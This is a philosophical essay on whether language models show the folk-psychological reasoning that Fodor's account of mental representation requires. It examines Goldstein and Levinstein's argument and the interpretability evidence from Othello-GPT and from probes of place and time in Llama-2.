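# Folk-psychological reasoning and mental representation in language models: which patterns are required and whether models show them

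## The question and Goldstein and Levinstein's argument

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, we might say that a neighbour crosses the road because she wants coffee and believes the café opposite is open. Philosophers also say that a creature "has a folk psychology" if it has these mental states. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer questions and carry out long tasks, and it is natural to explain their behaviour in the same way. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such explanations are ever literally true.

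Much of the disagreement concerns mental representations, which are internal states that are about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Philosophers usually specify a representation's content by the conditions under which it would be true. For example, the neighbour's belief that the café is open is true if the café is open and false if it is shut. Creatures with beliefs also draw conclusions from what they believe and act to get what they want. If a language model reasons in these ways, that seems to be evidence that it has mental representations. The question is which patterns of reasoning it must show, and how reliably.

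In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) made this kind of test one part of a longer argument. Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein are philosophers at the University of Hong Kong and the University of Illinois, respectively. Their preprint appeared in June 2024, and the journal *Philosophy of AI* published the revised version, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), on 13 July 2026. Both versions have the same conditions and reach the same verdicts. The later one adds newer evidence, including experiments from 2025 that trace chains of computation inside a commercial model, and discusses software agents that plan and write code over many steps.

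Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons why it matters whether language models have beliefs and desires. First, people will deal with these systems more and more, so it matters whether belief and desire can really explain what the systems do or are only an elaborate metaphor. Second, some theories of welfare hold that to harm a being is to frustrate its desires, so whether a model has desires bears on whether anyone can harm it. Third, much writing on AI safety assumes that future systems will have goals and a view of how to reach them.

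### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. To produce longer text, software picks a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the extended sequence.

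The model is an artificial neural network, made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, the network receives the opening of an existing text and predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to improve that prediction. Developers repeat this over text that can total trillions of words. In a second phase, they train the model further on examples of good conversation and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. The weights no longer change when the public uses the finished model.

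Activations, by contrast, last only as long as the model is processing an input. The model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector for "cat" is the same whatever words surround it. As the vectors pass through the layers, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each one. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can come to reflect its connection with "class". The activations are the numbers at all these stages, and the model computes its probabilities from the last of them. Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that these temporary states refer to things in the world and have truth conditions. They set aside the separate question of whether the text a model produces has meaning.

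To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen property from the activations alone. Millière and Buckner (2026) illustrate the method with grammatical number in their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Researchers collect some sentences with singular subjects and some with plural subjects, record the activations at a certain layer as the model processes each sentence, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe then succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry information about number.

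Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If an experimenter edits the state that seems to stand for the plural so that it stands for the singular, and "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples", the model was relying on that state. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations directly impaired its ability to match verbs to subjects.

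### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions for representation from existing theories rather than proposing a new one, and ask whether language models meet each condition. They mainly consider naturalistic theories, which explain representation in terms of physical processes, and leave aside views on which representation is a basic feature of the world or depends on conscious experience. A reader who holds one of the excluded views could accept every experimental result they cite and still reject their conclusion.

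Carrying information is the condition with the longest tradition. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer reading carries information about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* only if, given suitable background conditions, P(*p* | *s*) = 1. Other theorists require only that the state make *p* more probable than it would otherwise be. The evidence comes from probes, which are classifiers that take only a model's activations as input. When a probe can nearly always classify correctly whether a cat is present, the activations carry information about cats.

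Causal efficacy is the requirement that the state help to produce the system's behaviour. A probe might succeed without any such state. It could recover the original input from the activations and then use what it learned in its own training to work out a property that the model itself does not use. Interventions guard against this possibility. Goldstein and Levinstein cite successful ones for grammatical number, factual associations and Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello.

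As Goldstein and Levinstein use it, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's condition is that representations must cause behaviour in ways that match folk patterns of reasoning. These patterns are the regularities, assumed in everyday explanation, by which beliefs and desires lead to further beliefs or to action. Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence in research on world models. A world model is an internal representation of how some domain is arranged and works that a system can use in situations it never met in training. They take world models as a sign that a system has gone beyond statistical association.

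Structural theories hold that a set of internal states represents a domain only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they represent. On a map, for example, distances on paper mirror distances on the ground. Language models contain vectors with similar properties. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure may not be enough, because several domains can share the same structure, and the match then does not determine which of them the states are about.

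Teleosemantic theories require selection, because they hold that a state's content depends on its function and that its function depends on how the state came about. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because toads that had them caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays a similar part, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. They think it irrelevant that the adjustment of weights, unlike mutation, is not random, because both processes make it meaningful to say that a state does its job well or badly. Predicting the next token plainly favours states that track grammar, but Millière and Buckner find it less obvious that it favours states whose function is to represent things outside language. They do cite an argument that the later phase of training,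 which rewards factual accuracy among other things, can give states that function.

Goldstein and Levinstein's first verdict is that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They think the case for this is strong, and they defend it against the objections that models have no senses to connect their words with things and that they are only "stochastic parrots", which recombine text without understanding it. They also acknowledge experiments in which models fail, and they allow that a system can meet the conditions to a greater or lesser degree. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of them to some extent, but they claim that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

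Goldstein and Levinstein leave open the second question, whether models have robust dispositions to act. Nearly every theory of belief and desire explains these states by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and a system could have the representations but behave too erratically for its actions to express any goal. Representationalism is the view that having a belief is having an internal representation with the right content and causal role. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action inconclusive on both views, but they expect the question to be easier for representationalists to answer because researchers can inspect the inside of a model completely. The preprint stated that models with both representations and dispositions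 to act would have a folk psychology, but the 2026 version omits that sentence. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting position as a cautious representationalist one.

### Fodor's condition

Goldstein and Levinstein take the condition from Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), which revived the language of thought hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into two claims: beliefs and desires are relations between a subject and mental representations, and mental processes are causal processes that operate on the syntax, or form, of those representations. Fodor stated the requirement about folk patterns most explicitly in "The Persistence of the Attitudes", the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987). José Luis Bermúdez reprinted the chapter in the anthology *Philosophy of Psychology*.

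Fodor opens the chapter by defending common sense with an example. A stranger telephones from Arizona and invites him to lecture on Tuesday, he agrees to arrive on the three o'clock flight, and days later the two meet at the airport. The meeting was easy to predict from ordinary assumptions about what people intend when they speak and how intentions lead to action, but it could not have been predicted from any physics of moving bodies. Fodor then stipulates that, to vindicate these assumptions, a scientific psychology must recognise states that meet three conditions. They must be open to semantic evaluation, as beliefs are true or false and desires are fulfilled or frustrated. They must have causal powers. And the generalisations that common sense tacitly relies on must be largely true of them.

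Fodor explains the third requirement, the one that matters here, with an example. If someone wants P, believes that P will not come about without Q, and believes that Q is within reach, then, other things being equal, that person will try to bring about Q. P and Q can be anything, but the P that the person wants must be the same P that figures in the belief, and the Q in the belief must be what the person then attempts. If the contents do not match in this way, the explanation fails. The generalisation therefore covers any subject matter by specifying how the contents of the various states relate to one another.

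For example, a woman wants to stay dry and believes that it is raining. She also believes that if it is raining, she will get wet on the way to work unless she takes an umbrella, and that there is one by the door. Here P is staying dry and Q is taking the umbrella. She concludes from the first two beliefs that she will not stay dry without the umbrella, and this conclusion and her desire lead her to take it. If she wanted to get soaked, the same belief about the rain would lead her to leave the umbrella at home. If she believed that the umbrella was broken, she would look for a raincoat. How her belief about the rain affects her behaviour depends on what else she believes and wants, in a way that makes sense given the contents of all these states.

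A system could also have an internal state that is on when it is raining and at no other time. This state would carry the information that it is raining at least as well as the woman's belief does. Suppose the state also causes the system to recite the seven times table whenever it is on, so that an experimenter who switched it off would stop the recitation. The state would then carry information and have causal power, but its effects would have nothing to do with rain. Explaining the recitation by saying that the system believes it is raining would require adding a desire that reciting multiplication tables in the rain would satisfy, and there is no reason to posit one.

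An awning with a rain sensor is a more instructive failure, because its behaviour looks sensible. When the sensor detects rain, the awning unrolls and the café's customers stay dry. But it unrolls whether or not anyone is sitting underneath, and it would still do so if the owner wanted the terrace washed. The only connection is from the sensor's state to the awning's movement. Fodor's condition requires a pattern that holds across many combinations of beliefs and desires, so one fitting response in one situation is poor evidence for it. Experiments on language models have the same problem whenever a correct answer could come from one learned connection.

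Beliefs also cause other beliefs. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father causes him to believe that somebody killed his father, and if the first belief is true, the second must be too. Fodor thought one of the most striking facts about the mind was how often the causes of a belief are also reasons for it. When Sherlock Holmes recounts how he came to suspect the doctor's snake in "The Speckled Band", his account of his thoughts is also an argument that could convince Watson.

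Fodor thought that older theories of association had failed here, because nobody had found a way to explain a rational mental life in terms of associations. An association is a link by which one mental state triggers another without any rule or reason connecting them, as when the smell of chalk brings a schoolroom to mind. In an inference, a thinker moves from one thought to another because the first supports the second, or because the thinker takes it to. Fodor's own solution relied on an analogy with computers. If thoughts are inner symbols, their form could determine what they cause, much as a key's shape determines which locks it opens, and logicians had already shown how to design formal rules that lead from true sentences to true sentences. On this view, roughly, someone thinks "It's going to rain; so I'll go indoors" when an inner symbol meaning "It's going to rain" causes, in the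 right way, an inner symbol meaning "I'll go indoors".

Fodor used the term "belief box" as a metaphor for the causal role of a symbol that functions as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, sentences in the belief box interact with desires, along the lines of decision theory, to produce further sentences or commands to act. The condition about folk patterns does not mention inner sentences, so a network of vectors could in principle satisfy it without them, although Fodor knew of no rival proposal that would vindicate belief and desire.

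Fodor meant the generalisations to hold only "other things being equal", and denied that this made them empty. Geologists still accept that a meandering river erodes its outside bank, even though this fails if the river freezes or someone builds a dam. Similarly, a woman may believe that it is raining, want to stay dry and still forget her umbrella. One such lapse does not show that she lacked the belief, and one strange answer from a language model would not show that it lacks beliefs. It is harder to say how many lapses, and of what kinds, would show that a belief is missing.

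Critics have doubted whether Fodor's own account of human beings meets the requirement. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, examined his response to a thought experiment about a distant planet that is just like Earth except that a different liquid flows in its rivers. Each person on Earth has an atom-for-atom double there. When a person and their double say "Water is wet", common sense gives them beliefs about different liquids, although their brains are alike. Fodor answered that scientific psychology should classify mental states by a "narrow" content that the doubles share. Jones and colleagues suspected that states classified this way would not be true or false, and that the generalisations of common sense would not be largely true of them. If they are right, a strict reading of the requirement could exclude the states that a science of the human mind would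 use, and that reading would then be a poor reason to exclude language models.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor uses the three requirements to test whether a psychological theory accepts beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein instead use the third as a condition on mental representation in general, and treat belief and desire as a further question. This difference affects their two verdicts, because Fodor's leading example links beliefs to desires and action, and they reach no firm conclusion about action.

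### Why carrying information and having effects seem too little

A thermostat shows why many philosophers want some condition of this kind. A metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the heating. The strip carries information about temperature, and it also causes the thermostat's behaviour, since bending it by hand can turn on the heating. Few people would say the thermostat believes the room is cold. If carrying information and having effects were enough for mental representation, mental representations would be everywhere, and finding them in language models would not be a significant discovery.

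These two conditions also leave it unclear how a state could be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a frog whose neural state usually responds to flies but occasionally to bees. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the disjunction problem and traces its best-known statement to a 1984 paper by Fodor. Goldstein and Levinstein point out a related consequence of Dretske's strict definition. If a state carries the information that *p* only when *p* is certain, no state can carry false information. Intervening on a state does not solve this problem, because it shows that the state affects the output without establishing what would count as a mistake.

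The usual solution is to appeal to function. The frog's state has the function of responding to flies, so it is in error when a bee triggers it. Millière and Buckner describe a way to look for misrepresentation in a model once a theory of content has set such a standard. Suppose a model chooses a plural verb for a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the probe classifies the model's internal state as plural. If it does, they can shift the state towards the singular and see whether the verb changes. If the verb becomes singular, they have some evidence that a false internal state caused the error. This is a good test for error, but it does not address the worry about the awning, because a rain sensor also has a function and can malfunction without taking part in anything that deserves to be called reasoning.

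Unlike the condition on selection, Fodor's condition requires that a state combine with other states in ways that depend on what they are about. Goldstein and Levinstein show why this matters when they discuss the suggestion that models merely memorise their training data. They observe that a system that had memorised everything could still represent the world if representation requires only carrying information, but that memorisation may rule out representation if it requires reasoning that matches folk psychology. Two researchers could therefore agree that a model works by memory but disagree about whether it has representations, because only one of them accepts Fodor's condition.

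### Which patterns the literature tests

Goldstein and Levinstein do not list the patterns that a system must show, and they doubt that there is a definite answer to how closely its processing must approximate folk psychology before it counts as representing anything. Fodor also said that he lacked a "shopping list" of generalisations that an acceptable theory must honour. He thought that much of what common sense assumes about the mind is false, since much of mental life turns out to be unconscious. For there to be beliefs and desires, he said, "some of it at a minimum; lots of it by preference" would have to be true. But he found it hard to imagine a psychology of action that included beliefs and desires but not the kind of causal relations among belief, desire and intention that decision theory describes.

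The experimental and philosophical literature on language models has in practice concentrated on seven patterns.

- Tracking a situation and generalising is keeping a representation of how things stand in some domain up to date as new information arrives, and using it correctly in cases that training did not cover.
- Causal reasoning is judging what would follow if one factor in a situation changed while others stayed as they were.
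- Multi-step inference is reaching a conclusion by way of intermediate thoughts that support it, where an association would jump straight from question to answer.
- Systematicity is the tie between related thoughts by which whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
- Revising on evidence is changing or giving up a belief when new information counts against it.
- Consistency across wording and negation is holding to the same belief when someone rephrases the question, and rejecting a statement when one accepts its denial.
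- Acting so as to satisfy desires given beliefs is doing what would bring about the things one wants if the things one believes were true.

These differ greatly in importance in Fodor's own discussion. The last is close to the generalisation about P and Q, and multi-step inference is what Holmes does in "The Speckled Band". Tracking a situation is a more modest achievement, which an animal or a machine might manage without reasoning about the situation. Yet most of the experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein cite for folk patterns concern models that track a game, a hidden process, or places and dates. One study deals with causal reasoning about tools, and none involves desires. Their claim that models satisfy Fodor's condition therefore depends a good deal on how much reasoning it takes to track a situation. Othello-GPT is the case of such tracking that researchers have examined most closely.

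## Othello-GPT and the state of a board

Someone who hears only the moves of an Othello game has to work out the position and colour of each disc to know which moves are legal next. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a language model trained on such lists of moves does something similar. The pattern in question is tracking a situation and generalising to new ones.

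In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change discs several squares away, and the same move can be legal in one game and illegal in another.

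Li and colleagues gave their model, Othello-GPT, a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the model, a small eight-layer network, to predict the next move, with no reward for winning. They gave it no rules and no picture of a board, and its weights started out random, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4 from the lists of moves.

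On games outside the training set, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. A version trained on only about 140,000 human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

To test whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, and a model that had only memorised sequences should have failed on that quarter. The error rate was still 0.02%. Some positions in the test games may have arisen in training, since different orders of play can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so it would still have had to treat two different sequences of moves as equivalent.

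### What the probes found and what they might have added

Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square of the board, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Each probe was a small neural network with two layers. At the seventh layer of Othello-GPT, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Probes of the same design were wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random weights.

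Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that a probe may itself compute the information it seems to find applies here. The probes could have recovered the list of moves from the activations and learned the rules of Othello in their own training, in which case Othello-GPT might have no knowledge of the board. The probes did badly on the random network, which also preserves some information about the moves. This is only partial evidence against the worry, because a trained network might preserve the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

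A successful probe also doesn't show that a state tracking the board influences the model's choice of moves. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates by the map uses its information about the streets, but someone who can only soak up spilled milk with it does not.

### Editing one square

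To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues ran Othello-GPT on part of a game, chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as a different colour. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers still used information from before the edit, and in one case the next layer restored the disc's original colour. So they repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, then checked which moves the model predicted.

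For example, suppose Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. There are now black discs on C5, D4, D5 and E5 and a single white disc on E4, and it is White's turn. An experimenter edits the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white, but leaves the list of moves in the prompt unchanged. If the model relies on its representation of the board, its predictions should change as follows.

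| White's move | With D5 black, as in the real game | With D5 edited to white |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | legal, traps D4 | legal, traps D4 |
| E6 | legal, traps E5 | legal, traps E5 |
| C6 | legal, traps D5 | illegal |
| B5 | illegal | legal, traps C5 |
| D3 | illegal | legal, traps D4 |
| F5 | illegal | legal, traps E5 |

C6 was legal only because it trapped the disc on D5. The last three moves become legal because White now has a second disc to trap black ones against. The edit's correct effect on each move depends on what is on the neighbouring squares, so a simple link from D5 to some favoured move would not produce the right pattern. No legal game leads to the edited board, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white.

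Li and colleagues scored the predictions by taking the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board (five in this example). They counted each illegal move on this list and each legal move missing from it as an error, so a model that listed C6 instead of B5 would make two errors. In 1,000 cases with positions that legal play can reach, the model averaged 0.12 errors with its activations edited and 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases with positions that no legal game reaches, it averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without.

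These results answer both versions of the worry about probes fairly well. If the board had existed only in the probe's calculations, there would be little reason to expect the model's moves to match the edited board. No list of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so in those cases the edits can't have worked by altering a stored list of moves that the model then used to choose its next move. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the success on unreachable boards as a sign that the model generalises.

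The Othello results may not hold for other games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games. The best predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time, but none was reliable in every position. Probes could recover the position, but in most of the models this information seemed to have little causal effect on the next prediction, and probes often decoded the board correctly when the model chose an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a model may already be selecting a move rather than tracking the position, so earlier layers might still use a board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) is a benchmark of 10 million games for comparing how well different kinds of network track exact positions.

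### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, but these were wrong more than 20% of the time. They concluded that the model did not encode the board in a simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had done poorly because of the categories they were trained to predict. Linear probes for black, white and empty were about 75% accurate. Those trained instead to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") were up to 99.6% accurate.

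A disc that stays black is thus "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next. This is a sensible way to encode Othello because the rule that a legal move traps "yours" between two of "mine" then applies to both players. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. The encoding also affects what the states represent. In the example above, the state for D5 would represent the disc as belonging to White's opponent, and the edit would make it represent the disc as belonging to White.

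The discovery eased the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computes the state of the board. That state is not in general a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe can do little of the computation, and the network must have done most of it. The discovery also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors on average.

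Nanda and colleagues found that the model's representation of the board did not fully explain how it found legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then and a larger share of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Edits to the board representation still worked in these late positions, and the researchers suggested that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves.

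Later work found similar results in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between about 3% and 6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations directly, without probes, and found that they matched closely after a simple mapping aligned them. They consider this stronger evidence than probes provide that the models represent the board. The comparison doesn't depend on a probe, but similar models could also share features that have little to do with the board. It also doesn't show which features guide the moves, so the edits remain the better evidence on that point.

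### A patchwork of local rules

None of this explains how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board or uses it to produce a move. It might use a short general procedure, such as checking every line from an empty square for trapped discs. Lin and colleagues (*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, 2024) proposed instead that the model uses a large number of independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

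One example is a single unit in the second layer that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, since a disc on A4 may have trapped B4 and C4 against D4, which would make all three belong to the player who has just moved. But the unit responds whatever colour the discs are, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. It also does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

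The model also seemed to choose moves using many separate rules. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of these, they found a unit in the middle or later layers that almost perfectly detected the arrangement or a group of arrangements permitting the same move. Other units responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which is a rough guide to which squares are likely to be open. Lin and colleagues called their report interim and could not rule out that the model had also learned a single compact procedure.

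Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, followed up this work by fitting a small decision tree to each unit, to test whether a few conditions on the board could predict when it responds. The trees predicted the responses well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one later layer. When they switched off the units that matched a particular arrangement, the model got much worse at predicting the move that arrangement made legal than at predicting the same move when a different arrangement made it legal. The effect was incomplete, though, and they concluded that rule-like parts work alongside more distributed ones.

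The patchwork is compatible with a representation of the board. In Singh and colleagues' account, the earlier layers build the representation and the later ones apply rules to it. The rules for choosing moves have conditions such as "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", and decision trees fitted to the model's internal board worked about as well as trees fitted to the real one. The dispute is mainly about how the model builds and uses its representation.

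### Is a patchwork a folk pattern?

A person who has learned Othello understands what trapping is and can apply the idea to any line on the board. We would explain her move by saying that she believes a move must trap a disc and sees that this one does. Othello-GPT may have nothing that corresponds to her belief that a move must trap a disc. Many of its local rules are only roughly correct and have to compensate for one another's errors, so they look more like a large collection of associations than like reasoning from a principle.

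But folk patterns are regularities in how states with content affect one another, and everyday explanations don't depend on how many mechanisms produce them. One such regularity holds very widely in Othello-GPT. When its states represent an empty square at one end of a line of the opponent's discs and one of the mover's own discs at the other, it predicts a move to the empty square. Many small rules could together produce this regularity. The state for D5 affects the prediction of B5 only in combination with the states for B5 and C5, whereas the awning with a rain sensor has one state with one effect.

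Readers who replied to Lin and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks, and that its structure would be hard to see if a machine performed them all at once. The obvious method is to update the board after every move, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and cannot feed a finished earlier board back into the computation of the next. A patchwork of local checks may be close to the best that such a network can do. Taken alone, the patchwork is therefore weak evidence against folk reasoning. It is more useful to ask how widely the regularity holds and what else the model can do with the board.

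Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide encouraging evidence in *MetaOthello* that this finding holds more widely. They trained each model on two versions of Othello at once. When the rules differed, the model largely used one board representation for both versions, and probes trained on one version could edit positions in the other almost as well as probes trained on that other version. When the rules were the same but the squares had scrambled names, the model's two representations looked unrelated at first, but a single rotation aligned them almost exactly, so their structure did not depend on particular tokens.

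Some sequences of moves were legal under both sets of rules but led to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced which rules the model followed to a small circuit in the middle layers. By steering this circuit, they could shift the model's predictions from a roughly even split between the two games to almost only the moves of one. The same representation of the board can therefore have different effects, depending on another state that registers which game is being played. This is closer to what Fodor's condition requires than a fixed link from position to move would be, although the models were small and the games artificial.

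The evidence on other uses of the board is less favourable. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on Othello draw on the board when they learn a new task. They assigned each position a 0 or a 1 at random, retrained a model on a small sample of games labelled this way, and examined its answers for other games. If the model learned in terms of boards, two lists of moves leading to the same position should receive the same answer, and lists leading to different positions should often receive different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network used for Othello-GPT) previously trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

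The trained models tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues also retrained models to output the entire board. Even when some squares were wrong, the legal moves often matched those of the real position. They concluded that a model often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out what is legal, and they linked this to the findings of Lin and colleagues. Retraining changes a model, so the result does not show that the original had no representation of the board. But beliefs ordinarily serve many purposes. For example, a person who has followed a game in her head can also say which colour has more discs. Othello-GPT tracks the board impressively for working out legal moves, but there is little evidence that it can readily use its representation of the board for other purposes.

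Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the patchwork of local rules may make the system's behaviour "less psychological", because the system does not use a few rules to manipulate representations in pursuit of a goal. They suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but "extremely complex and context-sensitive". This fits the evidence that the local rules operate on a board, and it is a reasonable defence of the claim that the system has a representation. It helps less with Fodor's condition, which concerns how the system uses the representation.

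Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish several levels of understanding and use Othello-GPT to illustrate keeping track of a changing state of the world. Their highest level requires compact circuits that connect many facts, and Goldstein and Levinstein elsewhere match this level with folk patterns of reasoning. If those patterns require compactness, the patchwork is a direct objection to counting Othello-GPT as having them. If it is enough that the right regularities hold, the objection is much weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein do not choose between these readings, and they can leave the matter open because they hold that the condition comes in degrees.

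### A grammar or a world

Goldstein and Levinstein also question how much Othello can show, because its rules are "essentially a kind of language" in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. A model of these rules may not include the grasp of physical causes and effects that they expect from a world model.

The doubt is clearest with the random games, because nobody played them and no physical board ever existed. The list of moves and the rules fully determine the position, much as the words of a sentence and the rules of English determine whether its subject is singular. An internal state that tracks the position can still be accurate or inaccurate, and tracking it is harder than most grammatical tasks, but the state could do all this without being about anything outside the sequences. Vafa and other colleagues extended the tests to street maps in 2024, with mixed results. Goldstein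 and Levinstein look for stronger evidence in models that learned about real places and dates from ordinary text.

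## Maps of streets, places and colours

Someone who knows where Paris, Berlin and Rome are can use a single picture of Europe to answer new questions, such as which of the three is furthest south. Researchers have looked for such pictures in language models. The relevant pattern is still tracking a situation and generalising, but the situation is now a whole domain, which in some cases the models learned about from ordinary text. The best-known favourable results date from 2021 to 2023 and concern models much weaker than current ones.

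### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They compiled nearly 40,000 names of places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", along with separate lists for the United States and New York City. Three further lists covered time: historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and newspaper headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude or the date. They did not train Llama-2 itself on any of these lists.

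Each probe's score is its R² on names outside its training set, which is the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. They scored 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for songs, films and books, and 0.75 for headlines. More flexible probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the model stores the information in a linear form.

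The map could still come from the probe's training rather than from the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training data, put every French town in the middle of France, and score well. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then applied them to that country. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a town's true location than it put the town itself, which would be 0.5 by chance. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for withheld countries, and from 0.26 to 0.43 for withheld boroughs of New York. The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial code, which the probe has to convert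 into human coordinates. They could not rule out that the model instead has a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual units in the network that respond to where or when something is. In the smallest model, they fixed one "time" unit at various values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film or a book "was written in 19…". The predicted decade changed in all three cases, so the unit affects the output, although three sentences are a small sample. But codes for place and time are static, like a map or a calendar, and Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that these codes are part of a fuller causal model that Llama-2 uses for inference.

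### Directions and colours

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested generalisation more directly, by looking at the answers of GPT-3, a text-only model. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the experiment, each prompt contained several small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a word for the position of the 1. GPT-3 then had to supply the word for a new grid. This was in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

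GPT-3 could name directions in grids of sizes that were not in the prompt. It could also correctly describe grids with the 1 to the south or west, even when all the examples showed the 1 to the north or east. Those examples tied only some of the direction words to grid positions, so the model had to get the rest from what it had already learned about how the directions relate to one another.

In a colour experiment of the same form, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired names of reddish colours with RGB values, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue light a screen mixes. GPT-3 could then match the names of blues to their values.

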